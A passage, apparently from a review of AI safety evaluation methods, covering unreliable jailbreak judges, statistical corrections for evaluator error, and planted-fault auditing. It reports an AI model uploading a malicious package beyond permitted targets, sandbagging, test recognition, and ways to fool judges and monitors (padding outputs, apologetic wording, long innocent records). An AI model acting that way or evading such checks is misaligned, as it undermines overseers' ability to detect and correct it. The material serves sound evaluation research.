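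The study measures how well judges separate real attack successes from apparent ones, which determines the published attack success rate. It is therefore strong evidence against trusting an uncorrected success rate, but weak evidence about judges in ordinary use. Some of the errors may be disagreements over definitions. The labellers counted partial compliance as harmful, as well as malicious code that would not run, and the earlier tests by Alloula and colleagues suggest that judges tend to stick to the definition they learned in training.

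Several figures in the paper contradict one another:

- The number of labels is 6,642 in the abstract and 6,442 in the list of contributions. The two batches of labels add up to 6,642, and the abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* in the ICML conference listing has the same number.
- The paper gives the 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the dataset and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages are the wrong way round, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts themselves look right, because the balanced subset needs 1,373 harmful replies, which is nearly all of them.
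- The judges' average accuracy before the researchers removed any difficult requests is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. Nothing in the paper settles which is correct, but both are close to chance.
- The paper mentions four attack methods in one place and five in another, probably because direct requests serve as a baseline.

The swapped percentages matter most. With the correct ones, people agreed with only about one in five of StrongREJECT's flags, although the paper describes the dataset as "relatively balanced". This share depends on how many replies the researchers took from each attack, so it isn't StrongREJECT's precision in general.

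Schwinn and colleagues also offer a remedy, ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 requests that are easiest to judge and raises average accuracy to 70%. Part of that gain comes from picking the requests on which these judges had already done best. A developer that tested only on those requests would learn little about the kinds of harm that are hard to recognise, which may be the ones it most needs to know about.

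### One classifier on five sets of outputs

Two other studies tested the HarmBench classifier. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared it with human labels on 596 replies. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used 100 replies from the JailbreakBench collection, half of them harmful, and then had a language model rewrite them all in other styles.

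| Outputs | Study | Accuracy of the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's own validation set | Gao | 90% |
| JailbreakBench sample | Eiras and colleagues | 83% |
| The same sample, rewritten as stories | Eiras and colleagues | 75% |
| Flagged replies from Gemma 27B to direct requests | Schwinn and colleagues | 58% |
| Flagged replies from Llama 3.1 8B to direct requests | Schwinn and colleagues | 45% |

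The top figure comes from a set that HarmBench's developers built to validate this classifier, and the bottom two come from samples that exclude the easy cases. The table therefore can't separate the effect of unfamiliar outputs from that of how each team chose its sample. It does show that an accuracy figure such as 90% means little without a description of the outputs it was measured on.

The obvious response is to check the judge again on the new kind of output. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of attacks that hide harmful text in codes and images, did this by comparing its judge, GPT-5 mini, with human labels on replies from the study's own tests. The judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies and missed 23% of harmful ones, for a kappa of 0.68. The paper also reports a harmful rate of 50%. These figures are consistent if 50% is the judge's rate and the labellers' rate was about 62%,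 in which case the judge undercounted harmful replies. The paper acknowledges that a fresh sample from the final set of tests would have been better.

Gao's study also shows how much a published result can depend on the choice of judge. Gao tested the HarmBench classifier and three general-purpose language models on the same 596 replies. People had judged about 270 of these replies (45%) to be harmful. The success rates in the table follow from Gao's figures for precision and sensitivity. The last column gives the share of correct "harmful" verdicts that were reversed by at least one of four harmless additions to the text.

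| Judge | Sensitivity | Precision | Success rate it would report | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% | 100% |

The same replies could therefore give an attack a success rate of 3% or 53%. The low figures probably reflect these particular judges more than language models as judges in general. All three are small, Gao ran them in compressed form with untuned instructions, and the study includes no large commercial model. The 100% in the last column is based on only 16 replies.

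### Changes of style and tone

When Eiras and colleagues rewrote their test replies as stories, the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate, the share of harmful replies it missed, rose from 0.12 to 0.36. On 50 harmful replies, that is 18 misses instead of 6. People who labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the old labels gave almost exactly the same verdicts as before, so the harm was still there. ShieldGemma's false negative rate rose from 0.50 to 0.70. WildGuard's rose from 0.02 to 0.12 according to the results table, though the text gives the increase as 0.12. The increase in the table amounts to five more misses, which could easily be chance.

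The increase of 0.24 is the largest that Eiras and colleagues found, and it applies to one judge and one style. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy, and a news style had mixed effects. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harm in the stories than before, but it wrongly flagged three more of the 50 harmless replies. A judge's weakness to a particular style therefore can't be predicted from another judge's results.

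Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether apologetic wording affects the safety judgments of 11 judges. In one test, each judge compared an answer with a copy that began with an apology. The two are equally safe, so the judge should call it a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the copy with the apology as safer, by a net margin of 97 points in the results table and "up to 98%" in the abstract. Command R favoured the answer without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

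Nobody compares near-identical answers in practice, so the 98% figure overstates the usual problem. In the more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added apologies to all of one model's answers. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points. Swapping the order of the answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points. Still, 15 points could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But judges that agreed more closely with people were not reliably more resistant to these effects, so a tester has to measure agreement and resistance separately.

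### Deliberate attacks on the judge

Anyone who wants a particular result can exploit the same weaknesses. An attacker might add harmless text around a harmful answer, address instructions to the judge, or use the judge's internal parameters to compute text that changes its verdict. Adding harmless text can be enough. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges that Eiras and colleagues tested, missing 2% of harmful replies, but it missed all of them when harmless text surrounded the answer. The HarmBench classifier withstood that attack, but its miss rate rose from 12% to 94% as the researchers appended more harmless text.

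Gao recommends specialised classifiers over general-purpose judges, because added text reversed only 3% of the HarmBench classifier's verdicts. But WildGuard is also a specialised classifier, so the advice holds for the HarmBench classifier and not for the whole type. The HarmBench classifier's parameters are also public, and an attack that used them reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the altered replies in Gao's study and found that all of them still contained the harmful content.

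The model under test can also produce text that misleads a judge, without any attacker. In one of four security incidents that Anthropic has analysed, testers had mistakenly left a cybersecurity exercise connected to the real internet, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. An automated monitor that Anthropic later ran over the record flagged about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when it was given only the messages, the actions and their results, without the reasoning.

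Long records can hide misconduct too. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that its current monitor caught 87% of a set of difficult cases in their original form, and 63% when a long stretch of innocent activity came first. It caught 32% when there was innocent activity both before and after, though Anthropic considers this arrangement less like its real system, which checks a record many times as it grows. Anthropic also had a staff member of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spend three weeks attacking the monitoring. The best strategy found in this exercise reduced detection to about 0%. A monitor's average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect misconduct by an opponent who has had time to study it.

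### Agreement among several judges

Schwinn and colleagues also tested whether agreement among judges is a sign that they are right. They used a concordance score,

S = 1 − H(p),

where p is the share of judges that label a reply harmful and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, a measure of how divided they are. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split about 0.19 and an even split 0. The researchers averaged the score for each of the 100 requests and compared it with the judges' accuracy. High agreement did not reliably mean high accuracy, and on several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously with one another while consistently disagreeing with people.

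A second result also suggests that the judges tend to make the same mistakes. One judge was 59% accurate overall but 30% accurate on replies that all the other judges got wrong. Another judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. If the judges made mistakes independently, each would be about as accurate on these replies as it was overall. A few of these cases may be errors by the labellers, so the human labels that every judge contradicts are worth rechecking.

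Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had somewhat better results with panels. Choosing members by their known weaknesses improved agreement with people and resistance to misleading wording, although even the best panel remained sensitive to it. Disagreement within a panel helps in deciding which outputs people should read, but they still need to read some of the outputs on which the panel agrees.

### Planting a fault and looking for it

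All these tests depend on people deciding which outputs are harmful. In a planted-fault test, researchers train a flaw into a model and give it to evaluators who do not know what the flaw is. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can check whether the evaluation finds it. The method suits evaluations that search for hidden tendencies, such as quietly writing faulty code, because nobody has a labelled collection of real cases.

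Anthropic has run several of these exercises, which researchers call auditing games. In an early one, three of four teams found a hidden objective in a model. Human investigators are scarce and can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the investigator in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to disclose it. An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model and submits ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any is correct.

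With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised the figure to 58%. How the researchers had trained the models mattered about as much. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluation team that had practised only on the easiest group would badly overestimate its ability.

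Tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not always help the investigator. The investigator never used one of the tools in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A technique meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because it led models to admit to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Testing each part of an automated audit separately therefore does not replace testing the whole audit.

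AuditBench measures hits but not false alarms, since all its models have a planted fault. It also allows ten guesses, so someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name the same ten every time and be right 71% of the time without questioning any model. The investigator doesn't have the list, but a developer that tuned its tools on these models could come to rely on it. A certifier should therefore use unpublished faults.

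Measuring false alarms requires testing models without a planted fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is the right design, but the samples are very small. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that flags half of all harmless models would flag neither of these two a quarter of the time.

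False alarms have been a problem in tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that a little extra training on the task restored a sandbagging model's full performance. But the training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

### What a hit or a miss proves

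In Anthropic's most recent exercise, described in the April risk report, researchers trained a model to start inserting bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. The audit did not detect this behaviour, even though the researchers had not trained the model to hide it when asked. Anthropic's separate monitoring of models in use did catch it.

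Anthropic reports that audits detected misaligned models in all its earlier exercises, but in one of them an automated agent identified only seven of ten models with odd behaviours. In another, a brief review found serious deception in all four faulty models, but also milder problems in the four models meant for comparison. Only one of the major exercises involved extensive work to make the flaw hard to find.

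A hit therefore proves that the method can find a flaw of that kind, planted in that way. It is much weaker evidence that the method can find flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training, which may be more diffuse and harder to spot. A miss proves more, as long as the researchers have confirmed that the model has the flaw, because one example is enough to show that an audit can pass a dangerous model. Anthropic considers its miss consistent with its existing view that audits may overlook behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the situations they cover. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, concludes more worryingly that fairly simple strategies would get a misaligned model through all the evaluations if it arrived at them undetected during training, though he is confident that Anthropic is right about this particular model. The two readings are compatible, and both imply that a passed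 audit should not be the only evidence for a model's safety.

The security incidents were an unplanned test of the same kind. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not shown that misconduct this serious was possible. The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets.

### Models that recognise a test

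A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's tools for examining a model's internal activity found signs in about 29% of transcripts that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, but its written reasoning did not mention this. Searching the reasoning for words such as "test" would have missed these cases.

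A model may behave better when it recognises a test, causing the evaluation to miss faults. To check for this, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test and repeated its evaluations of Mythos Preview. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, including cooperation with harmful instructions, while effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. Anthropic has no direct evidence that this technique would reliably expose a model that behaves well only in tests. It relies more heavily on records of real use inside the company, where there is no test to recognise, but those records are unlikely to include rare or extreme situations.

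Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the cybersecurity exercise, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. These percentages don't measure how often the models would cause harm on real systems, but they can't be dismissed, because Mythos 5 also stated that it was in a simulation during the real incident.

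If an audit misses a planted fault, the method may be too weak, or the model may have recognised the audit and behaved well. Either is a reason for a certifier not to rely on the audit. If the audit finds the fault in a model that shows no sign of recognising tests, the result may not hold for a more capable model that does recognise them.

### Stress tests to run

The first six tests apply to judges and monitors, and the last two to whole audits.

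| Stress test | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Have people label a random sample of flagged and unflagged outputs from each new model and attack | Whether the old error rates still hold; if they do not, the earlier validation does not cover this use |
| Rewrite labelled outputs in several styles without changing their content | How far verdicts depend on style; steady verdicts are reassuring only for the styles tried |
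| Add apologies or long harmless passages to outputs known to be harmful | How easily someone could hide harm from the judge |
| Run the judge on many thousands of harmless outputs | Whether attacks with many attempts would "succeed" through false alarms alone |
| Score the same records with and without the tested model's written reasoning | Whether the model's own account of its actions sways the verdict |
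| Compare the errors of all the judges in a panel on labelled outputs | Whether the panel adds protection or repeats the same mistakes |
| Mix models with unpublished planted faults and models without any, and do not tell the auditors which is which | How often the audit finds such faults and how often it accuses a harmless model |
| Repeat the audit in more realistic settings and with signs of test recognition suppressed | Whether good or bad behaviour in the audit depends on the model recognising it |

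## Correcting a reported rate for the evaluator's errors

If a team knows roughly how often its evaluator misses harm and how often it raises false alarms, it can estimate the true rate of harm from the flagged rate. Epidemiologists have done this with imperfect screening tests since Rogan and Gladen published a formula for it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to language-model judges. The correction can remove a large error, but if the error rates are wrong for the outputs being evaluated, the corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one.

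### Working back from the flagged rate

The flagged outputs are a mixture of harmful ones that the evaluator caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake. If θ is the true share of harmful outputs, then

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity),

and solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

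θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 flags 300 of 1,000 outputs. The corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or 14.3%. If 143 outputs are harmful, the evaluator catches about 129 of them and wrongly flags about 171 of the 857 harmless ones, which adds up to the 300 flagged.

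The raw rate is about twice the true rate here, but with the same error rates it would be below the true rate if more than two thirds of the outputs were harmful.

The formula can also produce impossible answers. If the evaluator had flagged only 150 outputs, the corrected rate would be −7.1%, because an evaluator with a specificity of 0.80 should flag about 200 outputs even if all of them were harmless. A slightly negative result may be due to chance, but a strongly negative one means the error rates do not apply to these outputs, and rounding it up to zero would hide the problem.

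### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate depends on three estimates: the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Lee and colleagues combine their sampling errors in one formula:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where p is the flagged rate among n outputs, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless cases in the calibration set. With 100 of each, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00021, 0.00118 and 0.00002. Dividing their sum by 0.70² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.4 percentage points. The approximate 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 14.3%, or 4% to 25%.

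If the requirement is that at most 5% of outputs are harmful, the evidence does not settle whether the system meets it, because the interval includes 5% even though 14.3% is well above that limit. The small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend gives an interval of about 2% to 24%, which also includes 5%.

About 84% of the variance in the corrected rate comes from the specificity, 15% from the flagged rate and 1% from the sensitivity. Most of the outputs are harmless, so a small error in the specificity affects the correction for many of them. Overestimating the specificity by one percentage point raises the corrected rate by about 1.2 points, while overestimating the sensitivity by one point changes it by only 0.2.

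Running the evaluator on more outputs therefore helps little. Even with a million outputs instead of 1,000, the margin of error would only shrink from 10.5 points to 9.7. Labelling more harmless cases helps more. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about 10 cases of each kind and then dividing the remaining labels according to

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)].

In the example this ratio is 3.3, so a team with 200 labels should aim for about 153 harmless cases and 47 harmful ones. With that split, the interval narrows to roughly 5% to 23%, and its lower end is almost exactly at the limit.

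All these intervals assume that the evaluator behaves the same on the new outputs as on the calibration set. If its specificity on a new model is 0.72 instead of 0.80, the same flagged rate of 30% gives a corrected rate of (0.30 + 0.72 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.72 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.62, or 3.2%. Judged by the corrected rate alone, the model would then pass instead of failing, although the evaluator flagged just as many outputs. The result changes from fail to pass when specificity drops to about 0.73. Such a drop is realistic, since earlier tests of the same judge on different models found larger differences.

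### Why multiplying by precision is not enough

A simpler correction multiplies the flagged rate by the evaluator's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does for attack success rates. In the example, 129 of the 300 flagged outputs are harmful, so the precision is 43% and the corrected rate is 0.30 × 0.43, or 12.9%. This is below the true rate of 14.3% because the correction removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful outputs that the evaluator missed, about 14 in the example. Dividing 12.9% by the sensitivity of 0.90 gives the true rate.

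Gao recommends the precision correction for the HarmBench classifier. It works well there because the classifier missed few harmful replies, and it lowers the reported success rate from 53% to about 45%, which matches the human labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, which missed most of the harm, the correction would leave the reported rate at about 8%. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not fix low sensitivity.

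Precision depends on how common harm is, so using a precision figure from a calibration set with a different share of harmful cases can also produce a wrong estimate. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases, the example evaluator's precision would be 82% (90 of 110 flags). Multiplying the flagged rate by that precision gives an estimated harm rate of 24.5%, which is far too high.

### Prediction-powered inference

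Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average of the machine labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the outputs. The analyst then finds how far the evaluator's flagged rate in the sample differs from the human rate and subtracts the difference from the overall flagged rate:

estimate = overall flagged rate − (flagged rate in sample − human rate in sample).

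Suppose the evaluator flags 30% of all outputs as harmful. People label a random sample of 200 of these outputs and find 26 harmful (13%), while the evaluator flags 56 of the same 200 (28%). The evaluator's rate is 15 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all outputs is 30% − 15% = 15%.

The same calculation can be written as 13% + (30% − 28%). In other words, PPI starts from the human rate and raises it by two points, because the evaluator flagged slightly more outputs overall than in the sample. This evaluator makes too many mistakes to justify the full adjustment. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ, chosen to make the variance as small as possible:

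estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (overall flagged rate − flagged rate in sample).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best weight. Here the weight is about 0.34, which makes the estimate 13.7%. If the evaluator were useless, the weight would be close to zero and the estimate would be close to the human rate.

The table compares the methods on the example, using the variance formulas from Lee and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues. It assumes a true rate of 14.3% and 1,000 machine-scored outputs in addition to the human-labelled ones.

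| Method | Human labels | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 200 random outputs | 10% to 19% |
| Human labels alone | 200 random outputs | 9% to 19% |
| PPI | 200 random outputs | 8% to 21% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 200 random outputs | 6% to 23% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100 harmful and 100 harmless | 4% to 25% |

With 200 random labels, a team could show that the model exceeds the 5% limit without using the evaluator. Rogan-Gladen does worse than the human labels alone because it uses them only to estimate error rates and leaves out the most direct evidence in the sample, which is the share of outputs that people found harmful. The last row may also require more labeling than it appears to, because a team that doesn't already have harmful cases would need to read about 700 random outputs to find 100.

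### When the evaluator adds anything to the human labels

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measures the benefit of an evaluator by how many extra human labels it is worth. With PPI++, the effective number of labels is approximately

human labels × 1 / [1 − ρ²(1 − share of outputs with human labels)],

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the evaluator's labels and the human ones. In the example ρ² is 0.29, which makes 200 labels worth about 260. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that an evaluator is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. This evaluator falls in between, despite catching 90% of harmful outputs.

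Lee and colleagues compared the variance of the Rogan-Gladen correction with that of human labels alone, assuming that the evaluator can score unlimited outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, the correction has the higher variance whatever share of outputs is harmful. If both are 90%, the correction has the lower variance only when between 17% and 83% of outputs are harmful. If only 1% of outputs are harmful, both must be slightly above 99% for the correction to have the lower variance. The correction is therefore least efficient for safe models, where certifiers would most like to use it.

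Lee and colleagues tested seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Arawjo's simulations contradict some researchers' claim that high agreement with people makes correction unnecessary. On 1-to-5 ratings, the risk of finding a false difference between two systems was highest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, a range often described as almost perfect. This is probably because a small consistent bias makes a false difference look statistically clear when the judge has little random error. On yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk but never removed it.

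### Random samples or stable error rates

PPI requires a random sample of the outputs in question, or a sample with known selection probabilities that the analyst can use to weight it. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, a team can seek out extra harmful cases for the calibration set, but the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity must be the same on that set as in use.

PPI can be biased when the calibration set isn't a random sample, as with the set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases. The evaluator flags 110 of the 200 (55%) and people call 100 harmful (50%), so PPI subtracts only five points from the reported rate and gives 25%. Rogan-Gladen gives 14.3% from the same labels. In simulations where the calibration and test sets had different rates of harm, Lee and colleagues also found that the PPI estimator was biased, while theirs was not.

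When the sample is random, PPI does better than Rogan-Gladen. Chen and colleagues proved that its variance in large samples is lower for any imperfect judge, and that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be. In their simulations of 2,000 outputs, with 20 to 200 labelled by people, both methods usually produced intervals that contained the true rate. But when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

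Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for 10% of each dataset. The 90% intervals for the win rate, which can only lie between 0 and 1, were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, which makes the Rogan-Gladen intervals nearly useless. Chen and colleagues did not report intervals from the human labels alone, but the usual formula for 41 to 49 labels gives widths of about 0.23 to 0.26. The judges therefore seem to have added little or no precision in this test, even with PPI++.

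Each paper is correct under the sampling design it assumes. The choice between them depends on whether the human-labeled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being reported. Choosing later cases based on earlier answers also breaks the usual assumption that the sampling plan is fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of PPI to AI evaluation make this assumption, although some newer versions allow adaptive choices.

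### Error rates borrowed from another model

Reusing one set of error rates for every model saves labels, and the Rogan-Gladen correction allows it if the evaluator has the same error rates on all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and biology questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

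| Method | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

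In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, and its interval excluded the true difference by a wide margin. The raw scores were also wrong, but by less. Using separate error rates avoided this false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful, even with twice as many labels. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size.

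Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, for each model separately. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator, 0 for one that guesses, and 0.70 in the running example. In biology, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, a clear sign that the two models should not share error rates. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a false difference between two nearly equal models. Finding no clear difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates. The check also requires labels for both models' answers, so sharing saves less labelling.

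### Evaluators near chance and faulty reference labels

The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so when J is small, a small change in the flagged rate causes a large change in the corrected rate. With a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.50, J is 0.05, and a change of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the corrected rate by 20 percentage points. PPI++ is less sensitive to this because it gives a weak evaluator little weight, but most of the information then comes from people. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when J is low, instead of searching for the estimator that gives the most favourable answer.

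No correction can make the result more accurate than the reference labels. If labellers overlook one in five harmful outputs in a random sample but make no other mistakes, in the example both methods will tend towards 11.4% instead of 14.3%. Adding more labels of the same kind will only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a set procedure for resolving disagreements.

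An evaluator's error rates may also depend on features of the output other than harm, such as its length or style. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long replies, correcting each group and then combining the results. But each group needs its own labels. Scales with several severity levels also require more labels, since a five-level scale has 20 error rates to estimate instead of two.

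### Testing against a pass limit

A certifier usually wants a decision as well as an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that passes a model only if the evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that it exceeds the permitted failure rate. The test converts the limit on true harm into a limit on the flagged rate. In the example, a model with 5% harmful outputs should have a flagged rate of 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 23.5%. The test then subtracts a margin from the flagged-rate limit to allow for sampling error in the flagged rate and both error rates.

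With 100 harmful and 100 harmless calibration cases and a 5% risk of passing an unsafe model, the margin is 6.6 percentage points, so a model passes only if the evaluator flags fewer than 16.9% of its outputs. But this evaluator flags 20% of harmless outputs, so even a model that never produced a harmful output would usually fail. It would take about 530 harmless calibration cases to give such a model a 50% chance of passing. A person who read 200 random outputs and found no more than four harmful ones could pass the model at the same risk.

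Feng and colleagues tested their method on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot replies. Compared with their method, PPI usually passed more of the models that deserved to pass, particularly when the judge was poor. Feng and colleagues still prefer their own method for diagnosis, because sensitivity and specificity show what is wrong with a judge. A team can get that benefit by publishing both measures alongside a PPI++ estimate.

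They also claim a finite-sample guarantee on the risk of passing an unsafe model, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the samples grow. With few labels or very rare failures, the real risk could be higher than 5%, and they suggest exact methods for such cases.

### Choosing a method and reporting the result

A team that can label a random sample of the outputs it is reporting on should normally use PPI++ and show the estimate from human labels alone beside it. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, but that is only the minimum for the statistics to be reliable, and a narrow confidence interval may take hundreds. If ρ² is below 0.2, the estimate from human labels alone is the better choice.

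Rogan-Gladen suits a calibration set that deliberately includes extra harmful cases, or one with a different rate of harm from the outputs in use. The team should first confirm the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity on the new model. To compare two models, it should label outputs from both and correct each model's rate separately. If J is near zero, or the labellers can't agree on what counts as harmful, no formula will make the result reliable, and the team should first improve the evaluator or the labelling rules.

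A report of a corrected rate should include the following, much of which comes from Fiedler's checklist:

- the raw flagged rate, the corrected rate with its interval, the method and the number of outputs
- the evaluator's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals and the number of harmful and harmless cases behind them
- how the team chose the outputs for labelling, which model produced them and any weights applied
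- for a comparison, J for each model and the difference between them, with an interval
- which sources of error the interval covers, such as the choice of outputs, the human labels and repeated runs of the evaluator
- whether the team chose the evaluator using the same labels, which Feng and colleagues warn against because it makes the evaluator look better than it is
- how far specificity would have to change to reverse the verdict, and the result with disputed cases counted each way

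## Auditing test items, scoring code and the test environment

To correct a measured rate for an evaluator's errors, teams need human labels for some of the outputs. They rarely collect these labels when the evaluator is test code, because they treat the test's result as the truth. But a task can be impossible to solve as written, and a test can accept wrong answers. The model may have seen the answer beforehand, or the software around it may affect the score more than the model does. To find these faults, teams have to audit the tasks, the scoring code and the test environment directly.

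A full audit starts by screening every task for signs of a defect, such as repeated failure by strong models. Experts then independently review the flagged tasks and a random sample of the others. The auditors run solutions they know to be right or wrong through the scoring code, look for ways the answers could have reached the model, and read transcripts of successful attempts. They also change the harness to see how much the score changes.

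### How a coding test grades an answer

The most detailed public audits concern SWE-bench and its successors, which take their tasks from real changes to open-source programs. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the change, and writes a patch (a set of edits). Hidden tests then grade the patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, while others check that nothing else has broken. The developers' own patch is the reference solution.

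*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Tests from real projects often don't meet this standard because developers write them to check one particular change after discussing what it should do, while a model sees only the written description.

The scores also matter for safety because OpenAI uses evaluation results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Faulty tests also occur outside coding. Epoch AI has had to repair its FrontierMath problems, and METR has revised its estimates of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

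### Why 59.4% is not the error rate of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by auditing SWE-bench. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark.

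OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the code that the description did not specify. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining seven had other faults.

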